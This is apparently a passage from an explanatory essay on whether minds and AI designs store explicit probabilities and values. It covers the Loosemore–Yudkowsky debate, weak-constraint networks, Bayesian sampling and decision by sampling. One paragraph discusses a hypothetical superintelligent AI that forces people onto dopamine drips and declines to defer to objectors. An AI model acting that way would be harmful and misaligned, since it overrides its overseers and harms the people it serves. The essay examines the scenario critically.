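In September 2005 Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, made a more sweeping version of the argument on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who wanted to build an AI that was reliably friendly to people. Loosemore accused enthusiasts for Bayesian reasoning of confusing a formula that approximately describes a system with the mechanism inside it. He compared them to astronomers who followed Ptolemy, who explained the movements of the planets with epicycles, circles that turned on other circles, and added more whenever their predictions failed.

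Yudkowsky replied that he used Bayesian inference and expected utility to measure the power of an intelligence. He compared this to measuring aerodynamic lift. Knowing how to measure lift isn't enough to build an aeroplane, but anyone who can't measure it is unlikely to build one. He also offered to bet that he could describe how AIXI would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named. AIXI is a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones a higher probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

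Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, answered that the astronomers would have said the same. They could have described any movement of the planets with an infinite number of epicycles, and they would still have been wrong about what moves the planets.

This is a good answer to the bet. If a framework can describe any behaviour given unlimited resources, its ability to describe human behaviour is no evidence that people use it. But it does not answer the comparison with lift, because nobody who measures lift believes the equation is inside the wing. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, had described intelligence as a complex "supersystem" of specialised, interdependent processes, so he did not think a mind was just Bayes' rule on a large scale either.

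The two men disagreed more about how to proceed. Yudkowsky had given up blind exploration and meant to understand exactly what he was doing before he built anything, because he was worried about what an unfriendly AI would do. Loosemore thought this was impossible.

### From local rules to global behaviour

Loosemore's reason came from the study of *complex systems*, which consist of many simple parts that interact and adapt. Most either behave chaotically or stop changing. A few produce orderly large-scale patterns that mathematicians apparently cannot derive from the rules for the parts.

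Loosemore's example was Conway's Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. These rules include nothing about movement, but one arrangement of five live cells, the glider, reappears one square away diagonally every four steps. Other arrangements, called glider guns, produce gliders indefinitely. Loosemore argued that nobody will ever find a function that takes the rules as input and gives all the regular forms as output.

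His claim is well supported for the Game of Life. Its patterns can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict what every pattern will eventually do. But people can still prove a great deal about particular patterns. For example, anyone can show that the glider moves by working through four steps on squared paper. So the lack of a general method doesn't prevent a designer from understanding the parts of a system that matter most.

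Loosemore then applied the lesson to AI. Designers often choose a reasoning system's parts, and the rules by which they interact, so that the whole system will reason well by Bayesian standards. He thought that even if the whole should be Bayesian, it doesn't follow that each part should be. A system of Bayesian parts might work well with a few tidy pieces of knowledge from its programmers, then gradually stop working as it learned from the real world. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which fit together well over a small area but not over a large one.

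PLN provides some support for this, since its developers had formulas for single inferences but still faced the harder problem of choosing which inferences to make. The support is limited because this difficulty doesn't show that such a system is impossible to build.

### The raven question

Between 2006 and the middle of 2008, Loosemore put his challenge to Wang and Goertzel on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He asked them to suppose that each concept in the human mind is an active process with some internal structure. In this hypothetical mind, a concept interacts with others through a list of numbers. These numbers are badly behaved functions of whatever the concept has encountered, so they do not correspond to a probability, a confidence or anything similar. The concept's behavior also depends on which other concepts are in short-term memory at that moment.

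Loosemore illustrated this with the question "Are all ravens black?" The list of numbers inside the concept "raven" is vaguely related to the probability that ravens are black, and normally the answer would be yes. But a psychologist asking the question may want the most bizarre counterexamples people can think of, such as a mutant, or a raven that has just had an accident with a pot of white paint. He thought that who was asking would then matter more than the numbers.

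The example shows that an answer can depend on much more than a stored probability, but not that the stored number has to be meaningless. Someone who believes that one raven in 100,000 is white could say yes to a child and no to the psychologist without changing that belief, because the two are asking for different things. A program like NARS could represent this by storing a second statement about what psychologists usually want. But a system that stored millions of statements would have difficulty identifying the few that were relevant before it answered. In Loosemore's account, the concepts already active in short-term memory influence "raven" directly, so no separate search is necessary, though he does not say how they would come to have the right influence.

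Loosemore then asked whether anyone could describe such a mechanism in a manageable probabilistic formalism without losing anything. He thought not, and Wang agreed. Loosemore also asked what use a tidy formalism would be if evolution had produced the messy mechanism because nothing tidier works. He suggested that tidier systems might never be able to learn the vague concepts a mind depends on.

Wang replied that he wanted a system that follows the same general principle as the human mind, adapting to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, and that he had never tried to duplicate the mind itself. He said NARS needs some numerical measurement of uncertainty to adapt in this way. He accepted that the numbers are not always the most important factor in a decision, and called uncertainty only a very small part of the design. He also suggested that messy concepts might follow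 some kind of logic at a deep level, though one very different from mathematical logic and probability theory.

Loosemore answered that Wang was free to design NARS differently from the brain only if a different design can reach full intelligence. He was asking what reasons, intuitions or "just plain hopes" Wang had for thinking it can. In his replies, Wang explains why NARS needs numbers but not why a system with them would succeed.

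Goertzel admitted that sensible behaviour on limited computing power might require nonlinear dynamics instead of probability theory inside the system, but he doubted it. When Loosemore pressed him for grounds, he said he thought that probability theory, with some additional heuristics, was a reasonable model of how people reason about facts, but it seemed to him a poor model of how they learn movements, direct their attention, recognise patterns and create things. His design at the time, Novamente, therefore used explicit probabilities for factual reasoning, where the brain seemed to do something similar, and mostly other methods elsewhere, such as simulated evolution for learning procedures and a simulated economy for allocating attention.

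Loosemore objected that psychologists had modelled only a small part of factual reasoning with probabilities, and that everything Goertzel had described was consistent with his own hypothesis being either true or false. He was right that Goertzel had not ruled the hypothesis out, but that did not make it probable, and he gave Goertzel little evidence for it beyond his doubts about the alternative.

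Yudkowsky conceded on the same list that a mind that evaluates probabilities is not automatically the best use of limited computing power. A programmer who needs to solve Sudoku puzzles should write a Sudoku solver, and one who already knows the answer should write a program that prints it. His intuition was that a probabilistic mind makes sense when the programmer understands part of the environment and expects the rest to have some unknown structure. He had tried to prove something of this kind in 2006 but had put the problem aside. Neither side had a proof about systems with limited resources.

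### A critic's objection in 2008

Loosemore also set out the argument in a paper on complex systems and psychology, which a blogger reviewed in March 2008. The blogger accepted that intelligence involves computations with no shortcut. An AI that makes plans has to search a huge number of possibilities, and if people could predict the result from its rules, they wouldn't need the AI. But the blogger argued that this unpredictability results from taking a logical approach to a hard problem, so it cannot be an objection to that approach. The blogger did concede that hard problems require approximations, which rarely follow from the statement of the problem and which researchers may have to find by experiment.

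Another reader commented that computer scientists have known since Alan Turing that they cannot predict the behaviour of programs in general, and that people write useful programs anyway.

Loosemore replied that the blogger had missed his main point. His argument started from an observation about mechanisms, not from the difficulty of planning or any other task. Systems that people call complex tend to have parts that depend on each other in tangled, nonlinear ways, and every serious proposal for an intelligent system acquires such parts once its designers include learning. He therefore expected a working mind to contain a few mechanisms that act as a kind of glue and have parameters with no meaning at the level of concepts. Nobody could deduce in advance that these mechanisms were necessary, and a designer who left them out would get stuck, however carefully the rest of the system was tuned.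 He proposed building and testing many different systems instead of spending years on a single one.

He added that researchers who ignored the problem would never find clear evidence of it, because they could always blame their failures on not having done enough work yet. He meant this as a warning, but it also weakens his case, because if every failure of logical AI can be explained by either the problem or unfinished work, the failures cannot show that his explanation is right.

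### Many weak constraints

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, describes a "Canonical Logical AI" as a system whose basic elements clearly stand for things in the world. It combines them into statements, attaches a degree of truth to each statement, and chooses actions by calculating expected utility. In the paper's other design, a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", many of the elements have no clear meaning, and each contains machinery of its own. The elements keep changing state to satisfy as many of the *weak constraints* between them as possible. A weak constraint is a preference, not a rule, so others can outweigh it. Such a system might still calculate numbers for truth or utility, but Loosemore says they would not play a pivotal role.

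NARS is hard to place in either category. It attaches numbers to statements, as a logical AI does, but Wang told Loosemore that the concepts in NARS are active too. He asked how anyone could tell an active concept from a passive one that a reasoning engine manipulates.

Suppose a system has to identify a white bird that croaks, and can switch on the ideas "raven", "gull" and "painted". The croak counts 3 for "raven" and 3 against "gull". The whiteness counts 2 against "raven" and 2 for "gull". Painted birds are rare, which counts 1 against "painted", but paint would explain a white raven, so having "raven" and "painted" on together adds an extra 2. Having "raven" and "gull" on together subtracts an extra 5. The system starts with everything off and a score of 0. Switching on "raven" raises the score to 1, and then switching on "painted" raises it to 2. No further change would raise the score,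 so the system settles on a painted raven.

None of these numbers is a probability, and the final score of 2 does not measure confidence. A mathematician could convert the scores into probabilities, but the system reaches its answer without doing so. The elements here have names for the sake of the example, but in the systems Loosemore describes, "raven" might itself be a pattern over many smaller elements with no names.

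Loosemore thought that such systems are robust because no single constraint matters much. One false premise can ruin a long chain of deductions. But the constraints must be largely independent for this robustness to hold. If 101 constraints each favour the right answer with a probability of 0.6, independently of each other, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Loosemore claimed that his constraints were highly independent, but constraints that a system learns from the same experience may share the same mistakes.

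He acknowledged that someone who builds a system from weak constraints gives up any mathematical guarantee that it will behave correctly. Such a system might be far more reliable than any that has a guarantee, but it might never be possible to prove this. In 2005 he had already told Yudkowsky that absolute guarantees of friendliness were impossible for this reason, though he did not rule out weaker indications.

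Loosemore is less cautious in his 2014 paper, where he attacks the scenario in which a superintelligent AI has the goal of making people happy and puts them all on dopamine drips. He argues that only a logical AI that treated its own conclusions as infallible would do this. He says any intelligent system would know that its reasoning can fail, so it would notice the contradiction and turn itself into a swarm system, which takes more context into account. He concludes that even the worst-designed logical AI will never behave like the one in the scenario. But he also says that the behavior of swarm systems can't be guaranteed, which undermines his guarantee about an AI that is about to become one. An AI could also know that its reasoning is fallible and still have no motive to defer to the people who object.

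The paper counts about seven billion working swarm intelligences, all of them people, and no working logical ones. But people share one basic design, so they amount to one success. Smolensky's dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn was also partly about whether human minds work this way.

### What trained networks have settled since

Large language models now write software and prove theorems using billions of weights that no designer gave a meaning. This removes Smolensky's doubt about whether networks have enough computational power for high-level tasks. It also confirms part of what Loosemore said, since capable systems do not need a designer who understands each number. The numbers can still have meaning in combination. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside networks that represent recognisable things, such as the pieces on an Othello board.

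These models do not settle the dispute about implementation either. A model that can describe both the raven chasing the crow and the crow chasing the raven has the ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained. But its success alone does not show whether it has learned something equivalent to symbolic rules or only an approximation to them.

The way developers train the models counts against another part of Loosemore's argument. He thought that designers could not work backwards from the behaviour they want to the rules for the parts. Backpropagation, the usual training method, does something close to this. It uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect the whole network's error, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. The resulting local rules may be as tangled as Loosemore expected, but nobody had to build thousands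 of different systems to find them. His point about guarantees still stands, because a low error on the training examples does not prove that the network will behave well in a new situation.

Yudkowsky's comparison with lift has also held up. In the main stage of training, the error is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Probability theory provides the measure of success but doesn't determine how the model works internally.

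None of this shows that a cleaner design could not work, since the success of one kind of system does not rule out the success of another. Loosemore's strongest claim covers every possible design, including untried ones, so a single system with interpretable numbers throughout and full general intelligence would refute it. NARS and PLN have not come close to that, as Loosemore would have predicted. But their developers have had a tiny fraction of the money, data and computing power that companies have spent on neural networks, so the projects' record is weak evidence about what a cleaner design could achieve.

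## The case for probabilities that emerge from networks and samples

Loosemore contrasted probabilities written beside statements with numbers that don't correspond to anything people have a name for. Psychologists have developed another possibility, in which a system follows probability theory without storing a probability beside any statement. A network's connections could combine evidence as the theory requires, or a mind could imagine cases and count how many turn out a certain way.

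### Reading words without rules

Interactive activation, an early network model of perception, began as an attempt to explain a puzzling finding about reading. In 1969 the psychologist Gerald Reicher flashed letters at people, covered them with a pattern and asked which of two letters had been in a particular position. People did better when the letter had been part of a word than when it had been in an unpronounceable string, or even alone. They could not have guessed the answer from the rest of the word, because both options made a word. After seeing WORD, for instance, they might have to choose between D and K.

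McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, explained this with a network that has a node for each letter in each of four positions and a node for each four-letter word in its vocabulary. Compatible nodes, such as those for an initial T and the word "time", excite each other, and conflicting nodes inhibit each other. When someone looks at a word, its visual features activate letters, the letters activate words that contain them, and the words send activation back to their letters. A letter in a word therefore becomes more active than the same letter alone.

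Invented words such as MAVE also make their letters easier to see. The model has no node for MAVE, but its letters partly activate "gave", "save" and "move", which in turn strengthen the activation of the letters. The model contains no rules of English spelling, even though a person reading MAVE seems to be applying them.

Common words start with a higher activation than rare ones, which works rather like a prior probability. But McClelland and Rumelhart did not derive the model from probability theory, and McClelland (2013) acknowledges in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* that it did not behave quite as the theory requires. If what a reader sees and what the context suggests are independent clues, each should multiply the odds of a word by a fixed amount, however strong the other is. The original model did not reproduce this pattern, which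 people showed in an experiment where they had to identify a briefly flashed word, such as "raspberries", after reading part of a sentence about jam.

### Posterior probabilities in a network

McClelland then shows that a network can get the probabilities exactly right if its connections have suitable values. Suppose a network has to judge whether it has rained. It rains on 30% of days, and the ground is wet on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. One unit stands for "rain" and another for "dry". Each receives a constant input, called its *bias*, and has a weighted connection from a third unit that switches on when the ground is wet.

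| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bias (logarithm of the prior) | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| Probability of wet ground | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Weight (logarithm of that probability) | −0.11 | −1.61 |
| Bias plus weight | −1.31 | −1.97 |
| Exponential of the total | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Share of the sum | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so units that can only add can still do the multiplication in Bayes' rule. The exponential function turns each unit's total back into an ordinary number, and the network divides each of these numbers by their sum. These last two steps make up the *softmax* function, which makes the outputs add up to 1. For rain, the result is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66. This is exactly the *posterior*, the probability of rain after taking the wet ground into account.

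The network computes the 0.66 probability that it has rained from the current evidence and doesn't store it. If the evidence changes, so does the probability. But the numbers that produce it have a meaning, unlike the ones Loosemore had in mind. Anyone who knows how the network works can convert the weight of −0.11 back into the 0.9 it came from. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, this network implements Bayes' rule.

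A single weight can still be misleading. Adding 2 to both weights would multiply 0.27 and 0.14 by the same amount and leave the output at 0.66. The weights would then be 1.89 and 0.39, and neither could be the logarithm of a probability, because such logarithms are never positive. The output depends on the weights only through their difference, 1.50, which measures how strongly wet ground favours rain.

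The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent of one another, both on rainy days and on dry days. Suppose the network has a second input, for the neighbour's drive, which is wet whenever the ground outside the house is. With the same weights as the first, this input would raise the probability of rain to 0.90, although it provides no new information. NARS keeps records to prevent this double counting, but this network has none. McClelland suggests treating clues that usually occur together as a single clue.

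The biases are also right for only one environment. In a town where it rains on 5% of days, the posterior should be 0.19, but the network would keep giving 0.66 until its biases changed. McClelland thinks that many perceptual illusions arise this way, from estimates that are roughly valid in everyday life but not in a laboratory.

A network that reads words has another double-counting problem. A letter helps to activate a word, and the word's feedback is then counted as further evidence for the letter. The computer scientist Judea Pearl solved this by removing each letter's own contribution from the feedback it receives. McClelland and his colleagues took a different approach in a newer version of interactive activation. At any moment, the network has one word selected, and one letter in each position. It keeps changing these selections at random, so that each combination appears in proportion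 to its posterior probability. If the word "time" has a posterior probability of 0.8, it is selected 80% of the time.

### Learning probabilities without counting

The rain network works because somebody chose its weights, so it doesn't explain how a brain could acquire such numbers by itself. Yet experiments suggest that infants can reason about probabilities before they can speak, let alone count large numbers or divide. In 2020, Shultz and Nobandegani presented a network in *Probability Without Counting and Dividing* that learns probability distributions from sequences of events without explicitly counting or dividing. They describe it as a sufficient explanation of how infants could succeed, which is a weaker claim than saying that infants' brains work this way.

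A simpler kind of network, the *perceptron*, can store a frequency in its weights. Its inputs connect directly to its outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, and *Probability matching in perceptrons* describes how researchers can interpret these outputs as probabilities. Suppose that food follows a signal 70% of the time. After each signal, the network adjusts its weights to move its output a tenth of the way towards 1 if food came, or towards 0 if it didn't. When the output is 0.5, the average adjustment is 0.02 upwards. When it is 0.7, the upward and downward adjustments balance, so the output stays near 0.7 and the network has learned the frequency without counting how often food came.

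### Probability as a tendency to imagine

The second mechanism produces probabilities by sampling. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, illustrate how people judge probabilities with someone at a village fair who wonders whether she can knock a coconut off its stick. She can remember or imagine some throws and count how many succeed. Sanborn and Chater had already argued that the brain is a Bayesian sampler that doesn't represent or calculate with probabilities, and only has to generate cases in roughly the right proportions. Statisticians often use sampling too, when a distribution is too complicated to calculate directly.

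In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard treats a person's probability for an event as a tendency, measured by how often her internal model of the world would generate that event. This tendency is a property of the model, just as a one in 38 chance of landing on 7 is a property of a roulette wheel. Icard illustrates this with the Galton box, in which pebbles fall past rows of pins into slots. The pebbles pile up in roughly the shape of a bell curve, although nothing in the box stores the curve.

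Icard's view answers an objection from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued that people could not store a probability for every combination of evidence they might meet. If a room may contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a sink and a stove, there are 32 possible combinations of objects and 80 conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a chair given a window and a lamp. With 40 objects, there are over a trillion possible combinations.

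Icard models the five objects with a Boltzmann machine, a network with one unit for each object and one weight for each of the ten pairs. The machine repeatedly picks a unit and switches it on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its weights to the units that are on. The chair unit is on 81% of the time if Icard fixes the window and lamp units on, but 24% of the time if he fixes the stove and sink units on instead. Neither percentage is stored in the network, and another part of the mind could estimate them only by running it.

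A machine of this kind for 40 objects would need just 780 weights, but it could not represent every pattern, because the weight between two units cannot depend on a third. For example, sinks and chairs rarely occur together, though Icard notes that they might in rooms with a minibar. Representing that exception takes a more complex network.

For Icard, the tendencies of a random process count as someone's probabilities only if they reflect how plausible things seem to her, respond to evidence and guide her choices. She can choose by drawing some samples, adding up how good or bad each action would be across them, and taking the action with the best total. In the earlier example, the walker's probability of rain is 0.3, and she would lose 10 units of comfort from a soaking and 2 from carrying an umbrella. Under the standard theory of choice, she should always take the umbrella. If she draws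 one sample, she takes it 30% of the time. With three samples she takes it 66% of the time, and with a hundred about 99%. Sampling can therefore replace explicit probabilities in a choice, but she still needs explicit values for the soaking and the umbrella.

Icard doesn't claim that every judgement works like this. He finds it very likely that P and NP, two classes of computational problem, are different, and he bases this on expert opinion and mathematical evidence, not on being able to imagine more scenarios in which they differ.

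### From samples to an answer

A person who draws samples still has to turn them into an answer. She could report the proportion that were positive, but if she imagined a single throw and it succeeded, she would be certain of hitting the coconut. Large samples would solve this problem, but the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it takes more than 25,000 to be almost sure of coming within 0.02 of the true probability. Zhu and colleagues propose that people hedge instead. If S of N samples are positive, the estimate is:

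(S + b) / (N + 2b)

This treats the person as having seen b extra cases of each kind, which pulls her estimate towards 1/2. With b = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3.

NARS uses the same formula to turn its evidence into a betting price, with k/2 in place of b. But NARS stores its evidence beside the statement, while a sampler generates new cases whenever someone asks, so the sampler's answers can change from one day to the next even if it has learned nothing.

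Hedging can make estimates from small samples more accurate. If an event has a true probability of 0.3 and the person draws two samples, hedging with b = 1 reduces her typical error from 0.32 to 0.19. But if the true probability is 0.1, hedging raises the typical error slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23.

It can also produce the *conjunction fallacy*. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who sounded like a feminist and not like a bank teller. People typically rated "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

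Suppose that in someone's internal model, Linda has a probability of 0.10 of being a bank teller and 0.08 of being both a bank teller and a feminist. To judge how likely Linda is to be a bank teller, the person imagines ten Lindas. On average one is a bank teller, so with b = 1 the person's estimates average (1 + 1) / 12 = 0.17. Judging the conjunction requires checking two things about each Linda, so the person may have time to imagine only two Lindas. The estimates then average (0.16 + 1) / 4 = 0.29. The internal model obeys the laws of probability, but the person gives the conjunction the higher number about 78% of the time.

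The result depends heavily on the difference in sample sizes. If she imagined ten Lindas for each statement, her estimates would average 0.17 and 0.15, and she would commit the fallacy only about 28% of the time, by chance. Zhu and colleagues give a reason for expecting fewer samples for conjunctions, but they choose the number to fit the data.

The original Linda experiment is also hard for the theory to explain because people see both statements together. If they checked both against the same imagined Lindas, they could never count more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Yet the fallacy is often more common when people choose between two statements than when they estimate a number for each. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples, so they draw new samples for each statement, and that they draw fewer samples when they don't have to give a number.

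### Other errors that sampling predicts

The same formula explains why people tend to avoid estimates close to 0 or 1. It also predicts that when people judge the parts of an event separately, the total will be too high. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* derives an excess of (M − 1)b / (N + 2b) for M parts that cannot occur together. With ten samples and b = 1, the estimates for four causes of death would add up to 0.25 more than the estimate for all four combined. Experiments confirm that the excess grows with the number of parts.

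A sampler is therefore open to a Dutch book. If a bird must be black, brown or white, the sampler's estimates for the three colours add up to 1.08 on average, so it would pay £1.08 for a set of tickets that returns £1. Zhu and colleagues reply that a mind that draws new samples for each question can't be consistent anyway, so it may as well aim for accuracy. But they concede that a different way of hedging would make the estimates consistent on average, and that people do not seem to use it. They suspect this is because using one formula for every question is simpler.

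Other errors depend on which cases come to mind first. People estimated that four pages of a novel would contain more seven-letter words ending in "-ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. The second group includes the first, but words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of. *The samplr package*, which introduces software for modelling such processes, reports that people also give lower probabilities when a question mentions unlikely examples. A sampler that starts from the examples in the question and moves gradually to others predicts this effect, which the hedging formula does not.

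### Noisy memory as a rival explanation

Sampling with a hedge is not the only possible explanation for any of these errors. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts explain many of them with a model called *probability theory plus noise*. They assume that people recall past cases and count them correctly, but misread each case with a small probability d. The average estimate for an event of probability p is then (1 − 2d)p + d, which is also closer to 0.5 than p is.

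If d equals b / (N + 2b), the two theories predict the same average. For the bank teller, d would be 1/12, which gives 0.17, and for the conjunction it would be 1/4, which gives 0.29. Costello and Watts also have to assume that conjunctions are noisier for the averages to come out in the wrong order. Even without that assumption, *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) shows that random variation produces some conjunction fallacies. So we cannot tell from the Linda experiment whether people hedge or misremember.

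The theories do differ about conditional probabilities. Suppose that 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so a frosty day has a 0.8 probability of being icy. In the Bayesian sampler, a person estimates this probability by imagining only frosty days, and with ten samples and b = 1 her estimates average 0.75. In the noise model, she recalls all kinds of days and picks out the ones she remembers as frosty. With d = 1/12, almost half of the days she picks were not frosty, and her estimates average 0.46.

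Zhu and colleagues tested this by asking 59 people about the weather in England, using the word pairs "icy"/"frosty" and "normal"/"typical". They combined the answers in four ways that should each average zero if the noise model is right. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler also best explained each person's average answers for 40 people, and the noise model did for 18. In a second experiment, with less closely related pairs such as "cold"/"rainy", the sampler did best for 52 of 84 people.

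But when Zhu and colleagues compared the models on the full spread of each person's answers, the sampler beat the noise model only if they assumed small samples. When they allowed larger samples, the noise model did about as well in the first experiment and better in the second. They also note that a noise model restricted to memories of frosty days would predict the same averages as their sampler. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people handle conditional questions than about whether they hedge.

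### Evidence from inconsistent answers

*Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people repeatedly estimated the same probabilities. Their answers varied most around 0.5 and least near 0 and 1. Small samples vary in the same way. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin give more varied results than ten tosses of a coin that nearly always lands heads. If people looked up a stored probability and reported it with random error of constant size, their answers would vary more evenly. This pattern is some of the best evidence for sampling over explicit storage, but it does not rule out the noise model, which also draws samples.

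Successive errors are also related. When people try to tap a key every three seconds for a thousand taps, their timing drifts, with occasional large jumps. Independent samples would not drift. Sanborn and colleagues explain the drift with an algorithm that makes each new sample by slightly changing the last one. A version that runs several such sequences at once, and sometimes swaps between them, also produces jumps. They conclude that randomness may help the mind explore possibilities and is not just a fault. Because tapping a key doesn't involve judging probability, these results do less to explain why people misjudge Linda.

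### Quantum models and the newest experiments

Another group of theories, quantum models of judgement, replaces the laws of probability with mathematics from quantum physics, without assuming that the brain is a quantum computer. These models represent a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the two, and considering the answer turns the arrow to that direction.

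For example, suppose Linda's description sets the arrow at 0°, "feminist" lies at 30° and "bank teller" lies at 80°. The probability of "bank teller" is cos² 80° = 0.03. Someone who first considers "feminist" gives it cos² 30° = 0.75. The arrow has now moved to 30°, which is 50° from "bank teller", so "bank teller" gets cos² 50° = 0.41 and the probability of both is 0.75 × 0.41 = 0.31. The conjunction seems more probable than "bank teller" alone because thinking about feminism has changed the person's point of view.

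*Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) combined this idea with sampling to make the quantum sampler, and tested it against the Bayesian sampler. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, 1,451 Americans each made 78 judgements about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win. The quantum sampler predicted their answers better in several tests.

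People overestimated probabilities, and their estimates for an event and its opposite did not reliably add up to 1, even when they answered both questions in the same block. This is a particular problem for the Bayesian sampler, because its hedge is symmetrical and the estimates should therefore add up to exactly 1 on average. The basic noise model makes the same prediction. A hedge that favoured "yes" could fix this, but the theory would then need an explanation for why people lean that way.

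The quantum sampler also draws samples, so its success counts against the assumption that the samples come from a model that obeys ordinary probability theory, not against sampling itself. The conjunction fallacy itself is not strong evidence for quantum models either. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) points out that data from a single conjunction fallacy constrain a model very little. Even a trivial non-quantum model can fit such data if answering one question changes the state in which the person answers the next.

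Huang and Busemeyer found that people who did better on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they check their first intuitions, made fewer errors with probabilities. A sampling theorist might expect this if reflective people draw more samples. But both the Bayesian sampler and the noise model had difficulty matching how the errors varied with people's scores. The quantum sampler did better, though it also had limitations.

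Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave the election questions to GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it to answer as 553 different people, matched to the original participants by age, gender, education and region. GPT-5 sometimes rated a conjunction above one of its parts, as people do. Unlike people, it never rated one above both parts, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 1. Early quantum models, which had no noise, predict this pattern. Nobody designed GPT-5 to follow quantum probability, so for now the match describes its answers, not how it produces them.

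## The case that choice needs no stored value, and the evidence from neurons

A walker can decide whether to take an umbrella by imagining a few days of weather, without a stored probability of rain. In Icard's account, she still needs one number for how bad a soaking would be and another for the nuisance of the umbrella. Some psychologists and neuroscientists think she can do without these numbers too, because choosing only requires her to find one option better than the other.

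### From values to comparisons

*Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) arranges theories of choice along a spectrum. At one end are value-first theories, such as expected utility theory, in which the brain gives each option a number and picks the one with the highest number. An option's number doesn't depend on what else is available, so someone who prefers a banana to a sandwich will still do so when the shop also sells cake.

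Theories in the middle keep the numbers but let each option's number depend on the other options. In regret theory, for example, a gamble loses value if the chooser expects to wish she had taken a different one. Comparison-only theories are at the far end. Vlaev and colleagues liken them to a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier of two objects without giving the weight of either.

In one experiment they describe, people judged what a 50% chance of winning £200 was worth by picking from a list. The most popular answer was £60 when the list was £40, £50, £60 and £70, and £100 when the list was £90, £100, £110 and £120. No stable value explains both answers. Someone who values the gamble at £60 should choose £90 from the second list, the closest option, and someone who values it at £100 should choose £70 from the first.

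In another experiment, participants felt an electric shock and then said how much of a 40p or 80p allowance they would pay to avoid 15 more shocks. They offered more to avoid a medium shock when the other recent shocks had been mild than when they had been severe, and about twice as much with 80p in hand as with 40p. Both experiments are evidence against the idea that people's values ignore context. They do not show that people have no values, because a mind could calculate a value and then adjust it to the list or to the recent shocks.

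### Rank among remembered amounts

According to decision by sampling, a theory that Neil Stewart, Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, people have no internal scale for money. Like the sampling theories of probability, it replaces a stored number with a process that runs when someone has to choose. The person compares an amount with a few others, from memory or from the options in front of her, and registers only which is larger in each comparison.

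Suppose the amounts she remembers are £5, £10, £20, £40, £80, £120, £150, £180, £400 and £1,500. A prize of £100 is more than five of these and a prize of £200 is more than eight, so the extra £100 makes a large difference. Prizes of £900 and £1,000 are both more than nine of them, so here the extra £100 makes no difference. Economists explain this pattern by *diminishing marginal utility*, the idea that an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many. In decision by sampling, the pattern arises because people come across small sums more often than large ones.

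She keeps a counter for each option, adds one whenever a comparison favours that option, and chooses the option whose counter reaches a threshold first. Suppose she is choosing between a 40% chance of £200 and a 70% chance of £100. Suppose £200 beats 80% of the amounts she remembers and £100 beats 50%, while a 40% chance beats 30% of the chances she remembers and a 70% chance beats 50%. If half of her comparisons are about money and half are about chances, the £200 gamble wins 55% of its comparisons and the £100 gamble wins 50%, so she will tend to choose the £200 gamble.

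Now suppose she has spent the morning looking at cars. Of the ten amounts that come to mind, one is below £100 and the rest are in the thousands, so each prize is larger than only 10% of them. The £200 gamble now wins 20% of its comparisons and the £100 gamble wins 30%, so her preference has reversed even though neither gamble has changed.

An observer could use these percentages, which look like values, to draw a utility curve for her. But the curve would be an as-if description, because her mind contains only remembered amounts and two running counts. Vlaev and colleagues point out that people who always compare things with the same context will make stable choices, so stability is not evidence against comparison-only theories. An experiment therefore has to change the context to test these theories.

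In April 2026 Chater told Singh (2026), in *Nicholas Chater On Behavioral Economics*, that he was "much more persuaded by the comparative story". He said a car buyer might notice that one car is better on three dimensions and worse on one, without working out how much pleasure either would bring. He also argued that because people are good at telling which of two objects is heavier but very bad at saying how heavy either is, it would be unusual for the brain to measure the pleasure of chocolate on an absolute scale. But he called it "a very open question" whether people calculate value at all. Being unable to report a magnitude doesn't show that the nervous system lacks it, so the question also needs evidence from neurons.

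### Neurons that track the value of juice

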